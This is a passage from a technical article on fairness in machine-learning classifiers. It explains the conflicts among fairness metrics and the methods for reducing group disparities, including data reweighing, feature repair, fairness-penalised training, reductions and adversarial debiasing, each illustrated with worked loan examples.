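Demographic parity also conflicts with other metrics when base rates differ. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap in their selection rates equals the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). That gap closes only when TPR equals FPR, meaning that good and bad borrowers have the same chance of a loan. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that demographic parity, in the form of equal average scores, contradicts calibration whenever base rates differ. Demographic parity can coexist with predictive parity if error rates are allowed to differ. For example, the bank could approve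 25 people in each group, 20 of whom repay, but it would then turn away two-thirds of the good borrowers in group A and one-third of those in group B.

None of this depends on how anyone produces the scores. As Kleinberg and colleagues note, it applies equally to human decision-makers.

### How close a model can come

These theorems rule out satisfying all the conditions exactly at the same time, but they do not prove that reducing one gap always widens another. Suppose the bank obtains better data and approves 60 people in group A, of whom 54 repay, and 30 in group B, of whom 27 repay. PPV is 90% in both groups, so predictive parity still holds. The gap in true positive rates has fallen from 13 percentage points to zero, and the gap in false positive rates from 23 points to 11.

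Reducing one fairness gap can widen another. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) measures each gap as mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. By this measure, if equalized odds holds exactly, the gap in demographic parity and the gap in predictive parity (taken over approvals and refusals together) add up to a fixed total, so one can shrink only if the other grows. In *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024), a method that moved a model towards equalized odds widened the calibration gap between women and men.

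Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly satisfy their three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Smola and Smola give a simpler formula for the imbalance that remains when a score is calibrated. They measure imbalance as a weighted average of two differences in average score between the groups, one among people who have the outcome and one among people who do not. It equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the errors in one group, so halving either one halves the imbalance. The errors are the average shortfall from 1 among people who have the outcome plus the average score among people who do not. For group A in the loan example, the formula gives 0.3 × (0.28 + 0.42) = 0.21. With the same errors and base rates only 12 points apart, as in the COMPAS data, the imbalance would be 0.08.

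*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examines how often approximate fairness is possible in practice. It argues that practitioners rarely need exact equality and may accept, for example, a difference of 5 percentage points between groups. On a grid of possible rates and base rates, the researchers counted the combinations that keep group differences in PPV and both error rates within a given tolerance. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. At 5 points, they still found many when the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%.

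They then took 32 pairings of a prediction task with a protected attribute, from data on school tests, loans, diabetes, employment and other subjects. For each pairing, they searched for a set of people to select that would meet all three conditions without lowering PPV, which they capped at 70%. They found such a set for 29 of the 32 pairings. One failure was a Ukrainian test of German, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. A task on travel times in New York had a slightly larger gap in base rates between racial groups, but the rates were closer to 50%, and suitable sets ranged from 5% to 55% of the population.

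This evidence is weaker than the figure of 29 out of 32 makes it seem. The search used the true outcomes, so it shows that a suitable selection exists, not that a model could find it from the features. Bell and colleagues leave that problem open, though they point to a method by Brian Hsu and colleagues (2022) that optimises for several of the metrics at once. The test is also easier to pass when few people are selected. In the diabetes data, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the outcome, and the only workable selections covered 5% to 10% of patients. Selecting 5% of the 520 patients with a PPV of 70% gives about 18 true positives and 8 false positives, so the overall true positive rate is 6% and the false positive rate is 4%. At such low rates, one group could have twice the error rate of the other and the two rates would still be within 5 percentage points of each other.

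Other researchers try to make the base rates equal. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider people or organisations whose behaviour depends partly on how an institution will classify them, such as firms deciding whether to comply with a regulation. In their model, the institution first randomises some decisions to equalise error rates. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties for each group until both groups comply equally often. Equalized odds and predictive parity then both hold, but the same decision may carry a larger fine for one group than for the other.

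Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, instead adjust the data to approximate an imagined world in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome. In that world, base rates are equal and the main group metrics do not conflict. They say this assumption can be justified if differences in base rates come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. Even then, a bank that uses the adjusted data to make loans is still repaid in the actual world, where the metrics can conflict.

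### Which metrics matter

If an institution cannot satisfy every metric, it needs to know which ones fairness requires. Chouldechova gives a practical reason to care about error rates. Suppose a higher-risk rating adds 100 days in jail. The average extra time for people who do not reoffend is then 100 days times their group's false positive rate. On the COMPAS figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of 21 more days in jail than white defendants who would not reoffend. The argument applies only where a high score leads to a penalty, and some agencies use risk scores to offer help instead.

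In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel reply that error rates mislead when groups have different distributions of risk. A false positive rate depends on how far a group's members lie from the threshold as well as on how the institution treats people near it. They call this the problem of infra-marginality. In the loan example, the bank applies one threshold to calibrated scores, yet the false positive rates are 30% and 7%. Most of the defaulters in group B have a score of 0, so the bank refuses them. If 100 more people from group A applied with a score of 0, the bank would refuse them all, and group A's rate would fall from 30% to under 9% without changing the decision for anyone already in the example.

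Closing the gap would usually require a different threshold for each group, so people with the same risk would receive different decisions. In earlier work on the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) showed that a single threshold is best for public safety, and that equalising false positive rates with the least loss of safety requires thresholds that depend on race.

The infra-marginality argument shows that an error-rate gap does not prove that a threshold is biased. But it relies on good risk estimates, which calibration alone does not guarantee. A bank could ignore everything it knows about individuals and score everyone at their group's average repayment rate, say 0.6 for group A and 0.3 for group B. The scores would be calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.6 nobody in group B would get a loan. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about redlining. The argument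 also does not remove the burden that Chouldechova measures, because people still spend extra days in jail whatever the statistical cause.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that fairness does not require most of these metrics. Hedden imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin with a known chance of landing heads. A predictor looks only at each coin's chance and predicts heads when that chance is above one half. The predictor seems to treat everyone perfectly fairly, whichever room they are in.

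Suppose ten people in the first room have coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten have coins with a 10% chance, while in the second room the chances are 60% and 40%. On average, half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. But the first room has a true positive rate of 90%, a false positive rate of 10% and a positive predictive value of 90%, while the second has 60%, 40% and 60%. Since a fair predictor can violate these metrics, Hedden concludes that they are not necessary for fairness. Calibration within groups is the only one of the usual criteria that this argument does not rule out.

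In *People Are Not Coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues object that the predictor in Hedden's example knows each coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a model scores a person from records about other people. What is fair when predicting coin flips may therefore not be fair when predicting what people will do. This objection limits where Hedden's conclusion applies, but it does not show that fairness requires equal error rates in lending or bail. The example seems to support only the modest conclusion that a gap in error rates does not by itself establish unfairness, though it can be a reason to check whether the features predict equally well for each group and whether the labels are sound.

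Schwöbel and Remmers argue that each metric may correctly express a different ethical principle, so a formal contradiction does not show that one of them is flawed. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) argues that the dilemma arises from judging one decision in isolation. Green proposes reducing both the social inequalities that make base rates differ and the harm that follows an unfavourable decision. Chouldechova's calculation illustrates the effect of reducing that harm. If a higher-risk rating added 10 days in jail instead of 100, the average difference in jail time between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend would fall from 21 days to 2, with no change to the score or its error rates.

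## Changing the training data

Once an institution has chosen a metric, the earliest step it can take is to change the training data. Most methods for doing this aim at demographic parity. The reasoning is that if group membership is unrelated to the labels, or to the features, a model trained on the data should select from both groups at roughly equal rates.

Suppose the 200 people in the loan example are past borrowers, and the bank wants to train a new model on their records. In these records, 60% of group A and 30% of group B are labeled as having repaid, so label and group are related.

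### Relabelling

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a method called massaging, which changes some of the labels. The bank first trains an ordinary model on the original records and uses it to rank the borrowers by their estimated chance of repaying. It then relabels the highest-scoring defaulters in group B as repayers, and the same number of the lowest-scoring repayers in group A as defaulters. These borrowers' labels are the hardest for the ranking model to predict, so changing them should least disturb the new model trained on the changed labels.

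Each pair of changes lowers group A's repayment rate by one percentage point and raises group B's by one. The gap is 30 points, so the bank needs 15 pairs. For groups of any size, the number of pairs is the gap times the sizes of the two groups, divided by the total: 0.3 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 15. If the bank ranks people by the three scores used earlier, the labels change as follows:

| Score | Group A, labelled as repaid | Group B, labelled as repaid |
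|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 48 of 60, now 45 | 20 of 25, now 25 |
| 0.4 | 12 of 30, now 0 | 10 of 25, now 20 |
| 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 50 |
| Total | 60, now 45 | 30, now 45 |

The result is an ordinary table of records, but 30 of the 200 now have false labels, since the labels in this example were originally correct. Kamiran and Calders themselves call massaging "rather intrusive", and Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) extend this criticism to pre-processing in general in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*.

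Kamiran and Calders also calculate how much accuracy a model loses by reaching parity. Equalizing a perfect model's selection rates across two groups, while keeping the total number of approvals fixed, lowers its accuracy by twice the product of the groups' shares of the population, times the original gap in selection rates. For the bank, this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percentage points. An imperfect model that produces scores can usually reach parity with a smaller loss, because the first decisions it changes are those it was most likely to get wrong.

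### Reweighing and resampling

Reweighing leaves every label alone and changes how much each record counts in training. The weight of a record with group S and label Y is

W = P(S) × P(Y) / P(S, Y).

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. For group A's repayers, the weight is 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.75.

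| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Group A, defaulted | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| Group B, repaid | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Group B, defaulted | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |

Each group now counts as 45 repayers and 55 defaulters. A mistake about a repayer from group B adds twice as much to the training loss as the same mistake about one from group A.

If a training procedure cannot use weights, the bank can resample instead, dropping or duplicating records until each cell of the table reaches its weighted count. Uniform sampling picks the records at random. Preferential sampling picks those nearest the decision boundary, on the assumption that past discrimination mostly affected borderline cases.

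Other methods add artificial records. Hort and colleagues list several that use SMOTE, which creates new records close to existing ones from a small group instead of copying them. Another method adds a copy of the whole dataset with everyone's protected attribute swapped. Synthetic records contain the same flaws as the real ones they are based on. Swapping the attribute also leaves the person's income and home district unchanged, so the new record may describe someone very untypical of the other group.

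The weighting formula uses only the counts in the table, not the model the bank will train or the metric it cares about. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested whether a genetic algorithm could find better weights. The algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights and trains a model with each. It then recombines and slightly alters the sets that do best on both predictive performance and fairness, and repeats this process for 50 generations. The researchers compared the evolved weights with the formula's weights and with equal weights on 11 datasets, and scored each approach by how good a range of trade-offs its models offered between predictive performance and fairness.

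The benefit depended heavily on the fairness metric. When the researchers paired accuracy with demographic parity, the evolved weights beat both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets. When they paired accuracy with a measure of gaps in false negative rates (the share of actual positives that a model misses), the evolved weights beat both on only two. With AUC in place of accuracy, the figures were seven and five. The standard formula was not clearly better than equal weights for either fairness metric. It may still narrow gaps without scoring higher, because the scoring rewards a wide range of trade-offs and a single fixed set of weights produces a narrow one.

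Saini and colleagues suggest that demographic parity was easier to improve because a model can narrow the gap in selection rates by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. This is called levelling down. In their toy example, a model approves neither of two people in group A and three of four people in group B. After reweighting, it approves one person in group B and still nobody in group A. The gap falls from 75 percentage points to 25, and accuracy stays at 67%.

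### Repairing the features

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, change the features but not the labels. They start from the idea that a decision which favours one group also reveals something about who belongs to it. If a bank approves 60% of group A and 25% of group B, an observer who guesses "group A" for everyone approved and "group B" for everyone refused will be wrong about 40% of group A and 25% of group B. The average of these two error rates, called the balanced error rate, is 32.5%, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

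Feldman and colleagues prove that if a decision rule violates the four-fifths rule, someone can guess people's group from its decisions with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group. For the bank, that limit is 46.9%. So if nobody can predict the group that well from the features, no model that uses only those features can violate the four-fifths rule. An auditor can check this without seeing the bank's model, but the check's reliability depends on how well the auditor can predict the group. The check is also less useful when β is small, because the limit is then close to 50%.

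If the data fail the check, the repair makes each feature's distribution the same in both groups while keeping everybody's rank within their group. Suppose each group has five applicants, with incomes in thousands of dollars:

| Rank in group | Group A | Group B | Repaired income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 44 | 57 |
| 2 | 60 | 38 | 49 |
| 3 | 50 | 32 | 41 |
| 4 | 40 | 26 | 33 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 25 |

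With two groups, the repaired value is halfway between the original values of the two people who hold the same rank in their own groups. A cut-off of 45 selects three people from group A and none from group B before the repair, and two from each after it. Feldman and colleagues compare the idea to a Texas law that ranks students within their school instead of across the state and admits the top tenth of every high school class to the state university.

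A partial repair moves each value a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value, so the new value is (1 − λ) times the old one plus λ times the fully repaired one. With λ = 0.5, the top income in group B becomes 50.5. This lets a bank give up some parity to keep more of the information in the feature. A full repair destroys far more information in some datasets than in others. Feldman and colleagues measured predictive performance as one minus the balanced error rate, this time for predicting the label. Full repair lowered it from about 74% to 72% on the Adult data, and from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing, on the German credit data with age as the protected attribute.

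The repair has several weak points. The bank must know a new applicant's group to repair their income, because 44 becomes 57 in group B but would become about 36 in group A. The repair also reverses the ranking of some applicants, so the one from group B who earns 38 now ranks above the one from group A who earns 50. Feldman and colleagues' version works only for features with a natural order, so they removed features such as occupation before testing it.

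It also repairs each feature separately, so combinations of features can still reveal a person's group. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half has high debts, so neither feature needs repair. In group A, the people with high incomes are the ones with high debts, while in group B they are the ones with low debts. A bank that lends only to people with high incomes and low debts would lend to half of group B and nobody in group A.

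### Learning a new representation

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, deal with all the features at once. They replace each person's record with a new description that should keep what is useful for prediction and hide which group the person belongs to. The description gives the person's degree of membership in each of a few prototypes, which are typical records that the method chooses. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2019), the probability that person x belongs to prototype k is proportional to exp(−d), where d is the distance between them. With two prototypes, at distances 1 and 2, the memberships are 0.73 and 0.27.

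Training adjusts the prototypes to minimise a sum of three terms, which *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) sets out:

L = a × Lx + b × Ly + c × Lz.

Lx measures how far each original record is from the version rebuilt from its memberships. Ly is the error in predicting the label from the memberships. Lz, the fairness term, is the absolute difference between the two groups' average memberships in each prototype, summed over all prototypes. The user sets a, b and c. The defaults in AIF360, IBM's toolkit, are 0.01, 1 and 50, with five prototypes.

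Even when Lz reaches zero, the decisions can differ between groups. Suppose there are two prototypes, with predicted repayment rates of 0.9 and 0.3, and a person's score is the average of the two rates weighted by membership. Everyone in group A belongs half to each prototype. Half of group B belongs almost wholly to the first prototype, and the other half almost wholly to the second. The average memberships match, but everybody in group A scores 0.6 while people in group B score about 0.9 or 0.3. With a threshold of 0.7, the bank lends to half of group B and nobody in group A.

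A handful of prototypes is also a crude summary of a population, and *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) criticises the method as inflexible and says it loses too much information. Later methods use neural networks. In the adversarial kind, an encoder turns each record into a list of numbers, a predictor estimates the label from that list, and a third network, the adversary, estimates the group from it. Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the encoder and predictor to minimise

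(prediction error) − λ × (adversary's error),

so the encoder does well when the label is easy to predict from its output and the group is hard to predict. Another kind uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses records and then rebuilds them. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes how researchers add a term to its objective that makes the compressed version a poor predictor of the group.

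Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, show how to match the adversary's objective to demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity. They consider an organisation that passes the encoded data to others without knowing how they will use it. One clean dataset could then serve many users, which is probably the most attractive promise of the approach. But *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that this benefit depends critically on how completely the encoding removes the links with the protected attribute, which makes it difficult for a regulator to certify such data. Even if one adversary fails to predict group membership from the encoding, a more powerful model trained later may succeed. Training can also be unstable when one group is much smaller than the other.

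Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if the encoding does hide the group completely and base rates differ, no method can bring the sum of the two groups' error rates below a certain minimum. In the loan example, if the bank lends to the same share s of both groups, its error rate is at least the distance between s and 60% in group A, and between s and 30% in group B. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 30 percentage points. Their average is at least 15%, the loss that Kamiran and Calders calculated for a perfect model. Zhao and Gordon also show that if the best decision rules for the two groups are similar, such an encoding leads to similar error rates in both.

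### When repaired data still give unequal decisions

Massaging and reweighing both make the label unrelated to the group in the training records, but a model trained on those records can still select the groups at very different rates. Suppose the new model sees only which of the three scores an applicant has, and not the applicant's group. Massaging changes the repayment rate in the training records to 82% at a score of 0.8 and 36% at a score of 0.4. Reweighing changes these rates to 76% and 40%. With a threshold of 0.6, the bank lends to the same people as before, 60% of group A and 25% of group B. The gap remains because the scores still predict the label and a larger share of group A has high scores.

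Massaging would work better if the model had access to the group. The model would then learn that 80% of the people in group B with a score of 0.4 repaid, and would approve loans to them, which would reduce the gap from 35 points to 10. Kamiran and Calders prefer to keep the protected attribute out of the decision. They consider it contradictory to use the attribute to make decisions that should not depend on it, and they note that the bank could be legally accountable for any resulting reverse discrimination.

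Experiments by Kamiran and Calders show that the remaining gap also depends on the type of model. On the Adult data, a decision tree's selection rate was 16.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Preferential sampling reduced this gap to 3.3 points and accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. For a model that classifies each person by the seven most similar records, preferential sampling reduced the gap from 17.9 points to 0.1. The researchers also found that massaging generally had more effect on models that react strongly to small changes in the data. An institution that changes its training data therefore has to measure the gap again after training.

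A more serious limit is that none of these methods can detect a wrong label. In the hypothetical town with two districts, the share labelled as good risks was correct for group *a*, at 70%, but 20 points too low for group *b*. Massaging and reweighing both keep the overall share of positive labels at 60%, so both would give each group a rate of 60%. That is still too low for group *b*, and now too low for group *a* as well. In the loan example, the original gap is real, and the same methods hide it. The bank cannot tell from its records whether a gap is real or comes from wrong labels.

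Kamiran and Calders judge their methods by accuracy against the recorded labels, and concede that this is debatable if a biased process produced those labels. They defend the choice by arguing that any alternative requires an assumption about whose labels are wrong.

Leininger and colleagues openly assume that every causal effect of the protected attribute on the outcome is unjust. They test two methods, fairadapt and warping, that follow a causal diagram starting from the protected attribute. At each step, the methods replace a person's value with the one at the same rank in the other group's distribution, given the factors that influence it. This resembles Feldman and colleagues' repair, but it also accounts for how features affect one another and adjusts the outcome.

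Leininger and colleagues ran 25 simulations in which they knew what the data would have looked like if the protected attribute had no effect. Models trained on the unadjusted data had gaps of up to 22 percentage points on the usual group metrics, compared with at most 3.6 points for models trained and tested on the adjusted data. They then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 68% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants. Adjusting the data reduced the gaps on four metrics from between 11 and 19 points to at most 2.5 points, and hardly changed the AUC.

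They also found that the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared. When they trained models on the original data with an increasingly strong penalty for unequal scores, performance fell on the original test data but rose on the adjusted test data. The rise follows largely from the assumption, because the adjusted outcomes no longer depend on the group, so a model that ignores group differences should predict them better. The simulations are good evidence that the methods work when the causal diagram is correct. For the mortgages, nobody can check the diagram against an unbiased world, and the data record whether a lender approved the loan, so the improvement is not evidence about who would have repaid.

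## Changing how the model is trained

A model trained on repaired data can still select groups at different rates, because its training objective doesn't include the gap between those rates. In-processing methods account for this gap during training, either by adding a penalty that grows with it or by setting a limit on its size.

### Penalties and limits

With a penalty, training minimises

(prediction error) + η × (measure of unfairness),

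where the user chooses η, and η = 0 gives the ordinary model. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, apply this to logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and turns it into a probability. Their penalty is the mutual information between the prediction y and the group s:

PI = Σ P(y, s) × ln[P(y, s) / (P(y) × P(s))].

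The sum runs over every combination of prediction and group, and the probabilities come from the average score in each group. For the loan scores, which average 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B, PI is 0.046. PI would be zero if the averages were equal, but selection rates could still differ because a bank decides by applying a threshold to each score.

Kamishima and colleagues tested the penalty on 16,281 records from the Adult data:

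| η | Accuracy | Selection rate, men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1% | 18.9 points |
| 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 points |
| 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 points |
| 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 point |

About 24% of people in the data had high incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate. At η = 30, the penalised model was barely more accurate than that, and it probably came close to parity by predicting a high income for very few people. An older method, which adjusts a simpler probabilistic classifier, cut the gap to 0.2 points with 81.3% accuracy. The penalised objective can also have many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves, even though better settings exist. In a test on artificial data, the results became unstable once η passed 200.

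Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, set a limit instead. They wanted to control the ratio of the groups' selection rates, as in the four-fifths rule, but that ratio is difficult to optimise. A small shift in the decision boundary changes nothing until somebody crosses it. The ratio is also not convex, so a solver can stop at a poor solution. They therefore limit a substitute, the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary:

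−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × dᵢ ≤ c.

Here zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to group A and 0 otherwise, z̄ is the average of z, and dᵢ is the person's distance from the boundary, positive on the side where the bank lends. This constraint is convex for logistic regression and similar models, so a solver can find the best model that satisfies it. The model can also make decisions without the applicant's group as an input, whereas Kamishima and colleagues' model has separate weights for each group.

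The covariance is zero when the two groups have the same average signed distance from the boundary, which does not guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose 90 people in group A are 1 unit above the boundary and 10 are 9 units below it, while 50 people in group B are 1 unit above it and 50 are 1 unit below. Both averages are zero, but the bank lends to 90% of group A and 50% of group B. Equal selection rates do not guarantee zero covariance either, although Zafar and colleagues write that they do in large samples.

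In their experiments, a tighter limit brought the selection rates closer together, but they acknowledge that they only observed this link and did not derive it. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) shows on a toy dataset that the covariance-style substitute tracks the true gap poorly. It proposes a curve that flattens far above the boundary, so that a few extreme cases count for less.

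The limit doesn't determine who gains or loses positive predictions. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, with age as the protected attribute, the constrained models equalised selection rates only by turning positive predictions for the better-off group into negative ones, because this reduced accuracy the least. Zafar and colleagues then tried a version in which nobody from that group could lose a positive prediction. This version gave both groups more positive predictions but was less accurate at the same ratio of selection rates.

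### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, limit the metric itself. For demographic parity, they solve

minimise error(Q), subject to |selection rate of group s − overall selection rate| ≤ ε for every group s.

Q is a randomised classifier, meaning a collection of models, each with a probability. For every applicant, the bank draws one model at random using these probabilities and follows its decision.

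A standard technique turns the limits into prices. Each constraint k gets a multiplier λₖ, which is the price of exceeding that limit by one unit, and the combined objective is called the Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λₖ × (violationₖ − εₖ).

Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player picks models to make L small and the other picks multipliers to make it large. Each round has three steps:

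1. Train a model that minimises L at the current multipliers.
2. Measure the gaps that this model produces.
3. Raise the multipliers on the constraints that it violates, and lower the others.

The rounds stop when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by changing strategy. The final classifier makes each prediction with a model picked at random from all those trained along the way.

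The multipliers give each person a penalty for approval and a penalty for refusal, which ordinary training code can handle as a label and a weight, without special fairness software. In effect, the method repeatedly reweights and relabels the data, each time in response to the gap that the last model left.

For the loan example, one multiplier on the gap between A and B is enough. Suppose it is 0.2. The error is the share of the 200 applicants whom the bank gets wrong, so each mistake adds 0.005. Approving one more person in group A raises that group's selection rate by 0.01 and adds 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 to the objective, as much as 0.4 of a mistake. Approving one more person in group B subtracts the same amount. For an applicant whose probability of repaying is q, the expected costs, counted in mistakes, are:

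| | Lend | Refuse | Lend if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | (1 − q) + 0.4 | q | q > 0.7 |
| Group B | (1 − q) − 0.4 | q | q > 0.3 |

If the multiplier were zero, both thresholds would be 0.5. Otherwise, a flexible model that takes group membership as an input implicitly learns a different threshold for each group. Post-processing sets these thresholds directly.

With a threshold of 0.5 on the loan scores, the bank lends to 60 people in group A and 25 in group B. At the new thresholds, it also lends to the 25 people in group B with a score of 0.4. The gap in selection rates falls from 35 percentage points to 10, and the error rate rises from 19.5% to 22%.

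Because a gap remains, the multiplier goes up. Once it passes 0.3, the threshold for group A passes 0.8 and the model refuses everyone in that group, which leaves a gap of 50 points in the other direction. No useful pair of fixed thresholds gives parity here, but choosing at random between the two models does. If the bank uses the earlier model with probability 5/6 and the later one with probability 1/6, it lends to 50% of each group on average, with an error of 25%. Everyone in group B with a score of 0.4 then gets a loan, while each applicant in group A with a score of 0.8 has a one in six chance of refusal. A bank that finds this lottery unacceptable can try a range of multipliers and keep the single best model, giving up some accuracy or parity. Agarwal and colleagues consider this feasible for two groups but too computationally demanding for four.

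The method requires group labels during training but not when the bank makes decisions. However, withholding the group at that point can greatly reduce accuracy. If the model used only the score, the most accurate way to reach parity in the loan example would be to refuse all 200 applicants. Group A outnumbers group B at both of the higher scores, so lending at those scores would give group A more loans, and the bank could balance this only by also lending to people with a score of 0.

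A model with more features can infer a person's group from them. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that neural networks trained for demographic parity often encode race or gender internally. The more strongly the researchers enforced parity, the more accurately they could recover race or gender from the network's internal state. They could also closely imitate a fair network's decisions by combining an ordinary prediction with a separate prediction of the group. Such a network treats people differently based on the group it infers, even without being given the protected attribute, which raises a legal question about disparate treatment.

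The reductions method also covers equal opportunity and equalized odds. It does not cover predictive parity or calibration, because these compare people who received the same decision or score, and each new model changes who those people are. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard information sheets on debiasing methods, notes that two groups can differ by up to twice the limit the user sets. Each group's rate may differ from the overall rate by up to that limit, ε, so if one group is above and the other below, a limit of 2 percentage points allows a gap of 4.

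### Adversarial debiasing

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, replace the fixed penalty with an adversary like those used for fair representations, except that it is trained to predict the protected attribute from the predictor's output instead of from an encoded version of the whole record. If the adversary does no better than it would without the output, the output carries no usable information about the group.

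What the adversary receives determines the metric:

- For demographic parity, it receives only the predictor's output.
- For equalized odds, it also receives the true label, so it gains only from information about the group that the label does not already contain.
- For equal opportunity, it receives the output for actual positives only.

Both models learn by gradient steps. A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let g be the gradient of the predictor's loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. The predictor moves against

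g − projₕ(g) − α × h.

The middle term removes the part of g that lies along h, so that improving prediction cannot also lower the adversary's loss. The last term raises that loss, and α sets how strongly.

Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (1, 2), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Without the middle term, the combined gradient is (0.5, 2). The update would lower both weights, and lowering the first reduces the adversary's loss. With the middle term, the combined gradient is (−0.5, 2), so the first weight rises and the second falls. The adversary's loss goes up and the predictor's loss still goes down.

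Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression on the Adult data and aimed for equalized odds:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and neither of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. But the true positive rates converged almost entirely through levelling down. The debiased model identified two more of the 590 high-earning women than before, and 222 fewer of the 3,256 high-earning men. If the positive decision were a loan, women who would have repaid it would have gained almost nothing.

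Zhang and colleagues prove that the chosen fairness metric is satisfied if both models converge and the adversary is strong enough. They acknowledge that neural networks usually violate the proof's assumptions about the shape of the loss. In practice, each model's best update depends on the other's current weights, so a step that improves one can undo progress in the other. Their early runs got stuck, often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They solved this by raising α with the square root of the number of training steps while shrinking the predictor's step size faster than α grew, but they still describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy". *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of in-processing methods, found the same problem. Adversarial debiasing gave scattered results with no consistent trade-off between fairness and predictive performance, so a user could not rely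 on a larger α to make the model fairer.

### Fair to each group but unfair to a combination

All the methods so far protect the groups that somebody lists in advance. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show how a model can pass on every listed group and still treat a combination of them badly. Suppose 400 people apply for a loan, 100 in each cell, and the bank makes these decisions:

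| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 approved | 0 of 100 approved | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 approved | 100 of 100 approved | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, so the model satisfies demographic parity on both attributes, even though no black women or white men get loans.

Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 18 yes-or-no attributes define 262,144 of them. Nor can a metric cover every conceivable subgroup, since any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule on the protected attributes can define, such as a weighted sum above a cut-off. For demographic parity, they require every such subgroup g to satisfy

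(share of the population in g) × |selection rate of g − overall selection rate| ≤ γ.

For black women in the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Multiplying by the group's share prevents chance results in tiny groups from counting as violations, but it also weakens their protection. With γ = 0.01, a bank that approves half of all applicants could refuse everyone in a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population.

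Training is again a game, this time between an auditor and a learner. In each round, the auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, and the learner trains a new model with a penalty for the violations found so far. The auditor's task is a prediction problem, because membership in a subgroup with an unusual selection rate helps to predict the decisions. Kearns and colleagues use this fact to prove that no efficient auditor can succeed on all possible data, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. In practice, ordinary learning methods often find the subgroups with violations, but an auditor's failure to find one does not prove that the model is fair.

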